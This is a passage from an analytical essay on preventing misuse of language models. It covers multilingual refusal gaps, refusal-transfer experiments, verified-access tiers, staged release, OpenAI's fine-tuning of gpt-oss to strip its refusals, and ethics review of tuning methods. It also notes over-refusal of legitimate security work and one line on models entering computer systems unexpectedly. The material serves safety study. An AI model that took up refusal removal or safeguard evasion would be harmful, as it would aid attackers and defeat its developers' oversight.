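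| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0, 36.0 | 65.8, 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0, 32.2 | 74.1, 8.4 |

Llama 3.1 8B handled risk badly in these languages, but its writing in them was also so poor that few of its answers could have been much use. The judge belongs to the same family as the top-scoring model, which may have raised that model's score a little but is unlikely to explain a gap of over 60 points.

Dombrowski and colleagues' formula multiplies ability by compliance, which shows where the danger would be greatest. The numbers below are invented and use quality as a proxy for ability.

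| Language | Answer quality | Compliance rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Moderately common | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Rare | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The risk is highest in moderately common languages, which the model writes well but in which it refuses too few harmful requests. As models get better at writing rarer languages, the same problem will arise there unless refusals improve too.

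Guard models have the same trouble with new languages as with new tasks. When Azime and colleagues tested them on classifying prompts in African languages as safe or unsafe, nearly half scored 53.1% or less, where guessing would score about 50%. A model of 270 million parameters, trained on the researchers' own data, was competitive with far larger ones, so the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of suitable training examples.

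### Evidence that refusals do spread

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap. Government AI safety institutes and partner bodies from several countries jointly tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, and people checked the answers. In every language, the share of acceptable answers was within about 10% to 15% of the English figure. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in some other languages. Meaningless replies were more frequent in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The models were larger than those Aziz and colleagues tested, and most of the languages were more common, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

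The best evidence for transfer comes from Krasnodębska and colleagues, who trained models to refuse in some languages and tested them in others. They started with two versions of Llama 3.1 that other people had modified to stop refusing, then used preference training on pairs that each contained a refusal and a harmful answer. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers in six of the less common European languages: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

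| Refusal training | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| All twelve languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Training on fewer than 3,000 English pairs removed most of the harmful answers in languages that the training did not include, but Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone is not enough. The larger model's results support this, since it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian, but the smaller model's results do not. The comparison also favours the twelve-language training because it used twelve times as many pairs.

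Refusals may not transfer this well everywhere, for two reasons. Both models had originally learned to refuse, so the training may have restored that behavior rather than created it. The languages are also not especially rare, and Aziz and colleagues put Polish in their most common group. Meta's own 8-billion-parameter release had been less consistent across languages, giving harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests in English and 34.6% in Latvian.

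*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also reports uneven transfer. After safety training in common languages only, Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 1.16% of requests in a translated test. Qwen3 8B gave them to 5.88% in the same test and to 23.39% in another, so the transfer could look nearly complete or rather poor depending on the benchmark.

### Current models

The safety gap between languages is much smaller in the strongest current models. GPT-5.6 Luna's safety score was about two points lower in the African languages than in English, whereas the open-weights models that Azime and colleagues tested scored 19 to 44 points lower. According to *Section 8*, a summary of part of the safety report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between seven languages.

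Those seven are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, all widely used. Models' general knowledge already extends beyond them. In Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude Fable 5.2 achieves 98.5% of its English score on a general knowledge test in Yoruba, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 achieves 87.0%. Refusal rates in Yoruba would show whether refusals carry over as well as knowledge does.

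New tasks also keep appearing now that models write and run code as agents. In Anthropic's tests of cyber-related requests to its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Refusals in agent tasks and in chat do not always change together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but somewhat more often responded badly to single harmful requests in chat.

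## Usage policies and control of access

Besides relying on refusals to prevent misuse, developers set rules for users, check who those users are, and decide who gets a model and when. Most of these measures make it harder for someone who wants to do harm to use the model at all, but leave the model's ability unchanged.

| Measure | What it mainly limits | After the weights are published |
|---|---|---|
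| Usage policy or licence | Opportunity, for people who obey it | Still applies to lawful users |
| Monitored service | Compliance and opportunity | Users can avoid it by running their own copy |
| Verified access | Opportunity, while allowing more compliance for approved users | Users can avoid it in the same way |
| Staged release | Opportunity, for a limited time | The delay is over |
| Withholding tuned models or data | Opportunity, for people who cannot make their own | Others can tune the published model |

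Effective dangerous capability is ability multiplied by compliance, and it can be roughly extended by also multiplying by opportunity, the share of would-be attackers who can get access. In an invented example, a public chatbot has an ability of 0.80 and answers 5% of dangerous requests from anyone, so the product is 0.04. A version for verified professionals answers 90% of such requests, but only 2% of would-be attackers get access, so the product is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.02, or about 0.014. If the developer publishes the weights and someone removes the refusals, every attacker can have a model that answers 95% of these requests, and the product rises to 0.76. The case for verified access depends heavily on the assumed 2%.

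### Policies and monitored services

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. It doesn't make the model worse at writing fraudulent emails or more likely to refuse to write them. People willing to commit fraud will probably ignore the policy, so it mostly influences businesses that have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

Policies are easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's computers and customers use it through accounts. The developer can screen requests and block some of them, which limits compliance because a filter can stop an answer that the model would have given. The developer can also close a person's account, which limits opportunity at least until the person opens another.

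Filters can miss harmful requests and block legitimate ones. The guard models that Jan and colleagues tested missed most harmful classification requests. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Cyber Verification Program* that its safeguards can also block legitimate work, such as penetration tests, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume that a determined attacker can get around a hosted model's safeguards. To estimate what such an attacker could obtain from OpenAI's o3, they tested a version of o3 without refusals.

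A company can also withdraw a hosted model, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the weights. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. Anthropic has since offered newer versions of both.

### Verified access

A penetration tester and a criminal may send a model the same request. Giving both the same response means either hindering the tester or helping the criminal. Better refusal training cannot fully solve this problem, because the request may contain nothing that distinguishes the two people. Verified access instead uses information about the person making the request.

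Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift at OpenAI from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses the most sensitive abilities. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to extend its programme for verified users to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes three levels of access: the ordinary model, a version with more precise safeguards for verified defensive work, and a more permissive model for specialised work with stronger checks. OpenAI also announced a programme for vetted life-science researchers when it released GPT-5 in 2025.

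In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security work with three.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, developing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
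| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants need evidence of real security work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report, and must state that they carry out background checks. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the Specialized tier.

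Approval does not remove every restriction. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data in all three tiers, and can narrow or withdraw access at any time. It normally requires customers to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients, and those clients may not send the model instructions themselves.

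The programme therefore raises compliance for a small group and tries to keep everyone else out. That is a sensible response to the trade-off between harmful compliance and needless refusals, but it restricts some legitimate users. An independent researcher can get only the lowest tier. In an earlier version of the same page, Anthropic also lists reasons for rejecting organisations, including the risk that someone could force them to hand over their access. An honest organisation might be unable to remove that risk because of the country it is in.

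### Staged release and withheld models

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users before others. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure widely used software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that early access gave these organisations time to find and fix weaknesses before similar models reached the public or malicious users. The company later extended access to more defenders as it developed better safeguards.

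The value of delaying access depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. A delay works well for software flaws, because a defender who fixes a flaw before attackers find it removes that opportunity permanently. It is less useful against fraudulent emails, because a bank can warn its customers but cannot stop them from trusting a convincing message.

Researchers can also withhold the models they train. Kim and colleagues did this but published their whole method. Wallace and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss for harmful ability, kept the resulting models private and published only an outline of the method. They also used some internal datasets, and note that assembling some of their data probably takes more expertise than a novice has.

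Withholding such data gives some protection against novices, but less against specialists who can create their own. Withholding a model gives even less protection if its only special feature is that it doesn't refuse, since thousands of models without refusals are already available online.

### Whether licences and account checks reduce misuse

There is little direct evidence that these measures work. Anthropic's programme page describes the checks in detail but gives no figures for how many malicious applicants they catch or how much misuse they prevent. The requirements make impersonation harder, though several rely on organisations to describe their own security truthfully.

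Some indirect evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports, which Wallace and colleagues cite, of people using language models for phishing and for attacks on software despite its usage policies. The reports show that a company running a hosted service can detect some misuse, but not how much it missed or how many people the checks deterred.

The evidence on licences is also mixed. Lin and colleagues counted many "uncensored" models, so licences have not stopped people from removing refusals. But many open licences allow users to modify a model, so removing refusals does not necessarily break the licence, and the count does not show what people later did with the models.

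Comparing misuse by verified and unverified users would not settle whether identity checks reduce misuse, because people who agree to the checks are probably more honest to begin with. A better study would introduce the checks earlier for some randomly chosen applicants than for others, and count how many legitimate users gave up or could not qualify.

The number of honest applicants rejected matters because most applicants are probably honest. Suppose 10,000 honest people and 20 attackers apply for access, and a check rejects 5% of the honest applicants and 90% of the attackers. It keeps out 18 attackers but also rejects 500 honest people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage an attacker could do with the model and how easily the 18 could find another model.

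Account theft is another weakness, since a thief can use a verified account as easily as its owner can. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic's Defense tier will require login methods that resist phishing and will no longer allow long-lived access keys. Comparing misuse before and after that date might give some evidence of whether these changes help, although Anthropic may also become better at detecting misuse in the meantime.

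### What changes when the weights are open

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the models come with the Apache 2.0 licence and a separate usage policy. Apache 2.0 allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the models, including commercially.

The usage policy still gives a law-abiding company a reason to avoid prohibited uses. But OpenAI cannot see what people do with copies they run themselves, and the smaller model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could remove the models' refusals or train them to be more harmful, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access.

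OpenAI advises businesses that build products on gpt-oss that they may need to add their own filters. These filters protect the customers of businesses that add them, but they don't stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's staff tried to find out how dangerous it could become, concentrating on the larger version and on biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues point out that developers had usually tested only the released versions of open models.

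They imagined an attacker with expert knowledge, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then played this role, using OpenAI's reinforcement-learning methods to remove the model's refusals and improve its results in each area.

Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below this threshold, so the researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. They also compared it with the open-weights models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

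The refusals were easy to remove. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, while the model performed as well as before on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This makes the results easier to interpret than those from Dombrowski and colleagues' short retraining, which made Llama's ordinary answers worse.

In biology, the largest change was on a set of long written questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate expert score of 20%. The difference may overstate the gain in ability, because the released model may already have been able to answer most of the questions. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to using a web browser.

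Laboratory work remained harder for the models. In one test, models had to find and fix errors in published laboratory procedures, and all of them scored below the median expert's 42%. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

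The cybersecurity results are a cleaner test of ability because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks. The researchers trained it on 264 challenges in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On harder challenges of the same kind, its score improved slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

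OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either area. OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, since at least one existing model did about as well on most tests.

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check the method: SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked highly urgent. The reviewers saw unpublished details of the data and methods, so their review was more valuable than one based only on the finished paper. However, OpenAI still decided which advice to follow and whether to release the model.

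### What a pass can show as methods improve

A test of this kind can prove that a model is dangerous more easily than it can prove that it is safe. Let $\hat a_{2025}$ be the highest ability that OpenAI's staff reached by fine-tuning gpt-oss, $a_{2025}$ the highest that anyone could have reached that year, and $a_{\text{later}}$ the highest that anyone can reach with later methods. Then

$$\hat a_{2025} \le a_{2025} \le a_{\text{later}}$$

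The first inequality holds because the staff may have missed a better method, and the second because attackers can still use the old methods alongside new ones. If $\hat a_{2025}$ had been above the "High" threshold, the later values would have been above it too, but it was below, so they could be on either side.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons they might have underestimated the model. Their training data was small and incomplete, their tools were simple, and further training on biological texts might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. But they did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the risk.

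The failures in cybersecurity are a particular reason for caution because most had little to do with knowledge of security. The model managed its time badly, misused tools, abandoned promising approaches and made too little use of hints, which the researchers classify partly as a problem with following instructions. Better general training could fix these faults, and anyone can apply a new training method to the published weights. This suggests that better instruction following could improve a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks even if the training data contains nothing about security.

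More attempts could also help an attacker. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. That may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but it would be hard to make hundreds of attempts on a live system without anyone noticing.

Small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, even when each release is correctly judged to add little. Suppose the best open model is 15 points below a dangerous threshold, and each new release raises the best score by 3 points. Each developer can truthfully argue that its model adds little, yet the fifth release reaches the threshold. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend looking at a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

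OpenAI's comparison also changed during testing, when Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. Their abilities strengthened the case that gpt-oss would add little. A developer can repeat its tests on an old model as tuning methods improve, and probably should, but by then it can't recall the model and can only warn people about it.

The tests also did not cover ordinary fraud, so a finding that a model is below "High" does not account for it. Fraud is one of the harms that instruction tuning seems most likely to increase, because the evidence suggests that tuning may improve persuasive writing more than rare scientific knowledge.

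### Rules in late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model. The pause limits the opportunity for misuse, and the delay temporarily limits the models' ability to do harmful tasks.

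Both decisions are voluntary and apply to only one company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits of frontier developers. He also considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

The US government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the dates that the White House announced in December:

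- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls.
- By the same date, each will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance with the accord.

The announced controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a different problem from a person asking a model for help with fraud. Auditors could examine both, but it is unclear from the published dates how closely they will look at misuse by customers or what happens if a company misses a deadline.

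A separate voluntary framework covers government testing of frontier models before release. The Trump administration reportedly completed it in August 2026 but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models. Some feared that customers would choose closed models that appeared to have government approval.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their availability in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give developers a strong reason to test an open model before publishing it. After publication, the Commission could order the developer to stop distributing the model, but this would not erase copies that people already had.

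### The dispute over open weights

The most practical argument for openness is that people can run and adapt a model without depending on its developer. OpenAI argues that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter. The larger gpt-oss model scored close to o3 on a test of health conversations, and a clinic can run it without sending patients' records to another company.

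Supporters of restriction can reply that a clinic rarely needs the most dangerous abilities of the most advanced model. The reply is reasonable for models well above the clinic's needs, but supporters who make it also concede that developers should publish many weaker models. It is less convincing in the case of security researchers, whose work may need the very abilities that a developer wants to restrict.

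Openness also limits the power of companies and governments. Anthropic decides who qualifies for its programme, with the US government involved at the highest tier. The export controls of June 2026 took two models away from everyone, including lawful users. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't risk losing access this way. On the other hand, the same power lets a developer correct a mistake. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in testing, the developer can add a filter the same day.

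The case for restriction is strongest where harm would be severe and defenders need time. Publishing weights is irreversible, while a developer that waits can publish later. Supporters of openness reply that waiting achieves little if another developer publishes a similar model anyway, as happened during OpenAI's tests. They can also point out that restrictions most affect small organisations and independent researchers, while a well-funded attacker may find a way around them.

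That reply supports the release of gpt-oss reasonably well, because comparable open models existed and OpenAI's best efforts left it below the threshold. It would not justify releasing a model that was clearly more dangerous than any other open one. For fraudulent emails, the decision probably matters less, since a fraudster can already download an older model that writes well enough.

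## Impact statements, ethics review and stakeholder consultation

By the time a developer decides how to release a model, researchers have often already published the tuning methods behind it. A paper on such a method can face questions about harm at four stages:

1. Before the work starts, a university ethics board or a funder may review the plan.
2. The authors may write an impact statement, which discusses how the work could affect society.
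3. When they submit the paper, they may also have to complete the conference's checklist.
4. During peer review, a reviewer with concerns can refer the paper to ethics reviewers.

University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in research, such as the raters who score a model's emails, and are less concerned with people who might later receive a fraudulent email. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which authors complete when submitting to the main language-processing conferences, states that a board's approval does not remove the need to discuss the work's effects on society.

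### What the conferences ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required an impact statement with every paper in 2020. The next year, NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist that built on those statements. The table compares NeurIPS's current rules with those of ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and ACL Rolling Review.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ACL Rolling Review |
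|---|---|---|---|
| Where authors discuss harm | Anywhere in the paper | In an impact statement, outside the eight-page limit | Anywhere in the paper |
| Guidance for authors | Compulsory checklist and a code of ethics | Guidelines adapted from the NeurIPS code | Compulsory checklist with a question about risks |
| What reviewers can do | Refer the paper to ethics reviewers | Refer the paper, and count unaddressed ethical problems against it | Consider the checklist answers in their evaluation |

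In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks researchers to disclose whether their approach could facilitate deception that leads to theft, fraud or harassment. This covers fraudulent emails, but NeurIPS doesn't ask researchers to measure the risk, so one sentence admitting that a method could help fraudsters would seem to be enough.

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS comment on risks and recommend changes, but the main programme committee decides whether to accept the paper, according to the conference's call for volunteers (NeurIPS, 2026). The committee rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation.

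Ethics review also comes late. NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint before they submit, so a method may already be in use when an ethics reviewer first reads about it. The reviewer can still improve how the final paper describes a risk, but can't withdraw a method that other people have copied.

### Two statements on related methods

InstructZero and AgentInstruct improve a model's performance on new tasks by giving it better instructions. Neither changes the model's parameters, so both work even on hosted models that users can't retrain. The two papers' impact statements are very different.

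Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InstructZero*, search for the instruction $v$ that gets the best results from a model $f$:

$$\max_v\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[h(f(v,x),\,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output and $h$ scores the model's answer against it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over examples of the task. The search works as follows:

1. Vicuna, a small open model, receives five examples of the task and a short list of adjustable numbers, and writes an instruction.
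2. ChatGPT follows the instruction on 20 other examples.
3. An optimisation procedure uses ChatGPT's score to choose new numbers, and the cycle repeats.

On the task of picking the stronger of two animals, accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.80 and then to 1.0 over three rounds. The method matched or beat two alternatives on all 32 test tasks.

The formula would work equally well for a harmful task. Chen and colleagues warn that people could use the method to produce "highly convincing disinformation campaigns, misleading narratives, and deceptive marketing content", and they call for safeguards and ethical guidelines without specifying any. The version published at ICML in 2024, *Efficient Instruction Optimization for Black-Box Large Language Models*, has a more general impact statement about misinformation, privacy and unequal access to technology.

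None of the 32 tasks tests the danger of disinformation. Most have a short correct answer, such as a sum or an unscrambled word, so a computer can score them. Disinformation has no correct answer, so the scoring function $h$ would have to measure how convincing a text is. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that the method would make propaganda more persuasive, though they don't rule it out.

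Crispino, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) describe AgentInstruct in *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners*. An agent based on GPT-4 receives a dataset's name, the possible answers and a few inputs without their answers. It looks up the dataset on the web and writes step-by-step instructions for other models to follow, which costs less than a dollar per dataset. Across 29 datasets, these instructions improved the performance of three models by an average of 17.8% over plain requests.

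Their impact statement mentions misuse only in general terms. Its specific concern is that models can state false things confidently. It cites better scores on two "safety-related" benchmarks, TruthfulQA and CivilComments, as a sign that the method can reduce the risk of harmful outputs.

Higher scores on TruthfulQA and CivilComments are weak evidence about misuse. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and CivilComments tests whether it recognises toxic comments. Both tasks are harmless, so a higher score means greater ability at something useful. A model that has become better at recognising abusive comments may be just as likely to write them. Ren and colleagues raised a similar concern about safety benchmarks in general.

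A reviewer could ask each team for two measurements:

| | InstructZero | AgentInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Does ChatGPT refuse fewer harmful requests when it gets an optimised instruction? | Does the agent agree to write instructions for a harmful task, and do the other models then refuse less often? |
| Ability | Do readers find misleading adverts more convincing when ChatGPT writes them from an optimised instruction? | Are the other models' harmful answers better with the agent's instructions than without them? |

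Measuring ability requires a model that already answers the plain request. Evaluating AgentInstruct also requires separate compliance rates for the agent and for the models that follow its instructions. Crispino and colleagues found that the same instructions work well across different models, so if the agent fails to refuse once, many models could use those instructions.

### Whether statements and reviews change research

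An impact statement doesn't show whether writing it changed the research. For example, InstructZero's preprint and published version have different impact statements, but a reader can't tell from them why the statement changed or whether ethics review contributed.

Ethics review can at least prompt revisions. NeurIPS reports in its call for volunteers that when the committee has rejected papers on ethical grounds, the authors have received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. It does not say there how many papers changed as a result or whether the changes made harm less likely.

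Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place before research begins, when researchers can still add an experiment or change a release plan.

Early review can change a project without making it less likely to cause harm. To find out whether early review reduces misuse, researchers would have to compare how people later used the results of reviewed and unreviewed projects, which would be very hard.

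Outsiders will struggle to study ethics review at NeurIPS, because authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. The conference's programme chairs could study it more easily. They already run randomised experiments on peer review, so they could ask a random half of the teams submitting tuning papers to test their models on harmful tasks, then compare the safeguards in the two groups' final papers.

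### Whom to consult about a general method

He and colleagues suggested engaging stakeholders but did not name any. Conferences raise the same subject. In 2024, when it published both InstructZero and AgentInstruct, ICML asked authors to consider whether their work could harm some stakeholders while benefiting others. For a method that could improve almost any writing task, that might seem to include everyone, but some groups have more to contribute than others:

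- People whom fraudsters often target know which messages they came close to believing.
- Fraud and security staff know which attacks they already catch and which take up most of their time.
- Ordinary users know which harmless requests a cautious model refuses.
- Developers who build on a method know what data they will add and which safeguards they will leave out.

Consultation can uncover harms that nobody thought to include in a test. For example, a bank's fraud team in Latvia might explain that customers can no longer recognise scams by their clumsy Latvian. A test in English would miss this problem. A company that fine-tunes models might say that it never adds safety examples to its data, which would make a test of the original model's refusals less relevant.

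Researchers still need to run a test to find out how large an effect is, because no fraud investigator can tell from experience whether a new tuning method raises harmful compliance by 2 percentage points or by 20. The usefulness of consultation also depends on who takes part. Researchers would learn little about the people who lose money to scams from a few interviews with security staff at large companies. Consultation is probably most useful early, when it can still influence what researchers measure.

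### Is a general method's harm foreseeable?

Researchers can object that a general method has no single foreseeable use. A team that reorders training data can't predict every use of the resulting model, and a list of hypothetical misuses would not tell readers much. ICML's *Research Ethics* largely accepts this argument. It expects authors to discuss risks directly associated with their methods, but unforeseeable or speculative uses of general-purpose methods "need not be addressed comprehensively". ACL Rolling Review similarly anticipates that many papers will be foundational research with no particular application, but it encourages authors to discuss risks if they can see a path to harm.

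The objection is convincing against demands for a complete forecast, but less convincing against a request to test a few harmful tasks. A method that improves writing in general could plausibly help with fraud, which the NeurIPS code explicitly mentions. Researchers who report gains on unseen tasks are also claiming that their method works on tasks they did not choose. Those tasks include harmful ones, and testing a few of them takes no special foresight.

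Such a test could be small. Suppose researchers give the same $n$ harmful requests to a model with and without their method, and it complies with shares $p_1$ and $p_0$ of them. If the results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

With 100 requests, a rise from 20% to 35% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a 15-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from 20% to 25% would be too small to detect reliably. Researchers would need about 560 requests for that difference to reach two standard errors, which is still a modest addition for a team that already tests its method on dozens of datasets.

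Measuring ability would take more work, because someone has to judge the answers. Three people rating 100 pairs of answers at a minute per answer would need ten hours in total. Researchers could save time by using a language model as the judge, but Jin and colleagues found that their automatic grader scored harmful answers much higher than experts did.

Researchers might adjust their methods until they passed a standard test, and a good result on today's model would not show what the same method does to a more capable one. Some subjects, such as weapons, are also unsuitable for a public test. A shared test would be better focused on fraud, harassment and similar tasks, which are less dangerous to publish and closer to the ordinary writing that tuning seems most likely to improve.

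Authors may also worry that a bad result would count against them. ICML instructs reviewers to reward authors who are open about negative effects on society, but it also lists unaddressed ethical considerations as a reason for rejection. A team that finds a large rise in harmful compliance and has no remedy might reasonably fear that the second rule will outweigh the first. Conferences could reduce this fear by judging whether authors ran the test properly and reported it in full, whatever the result.
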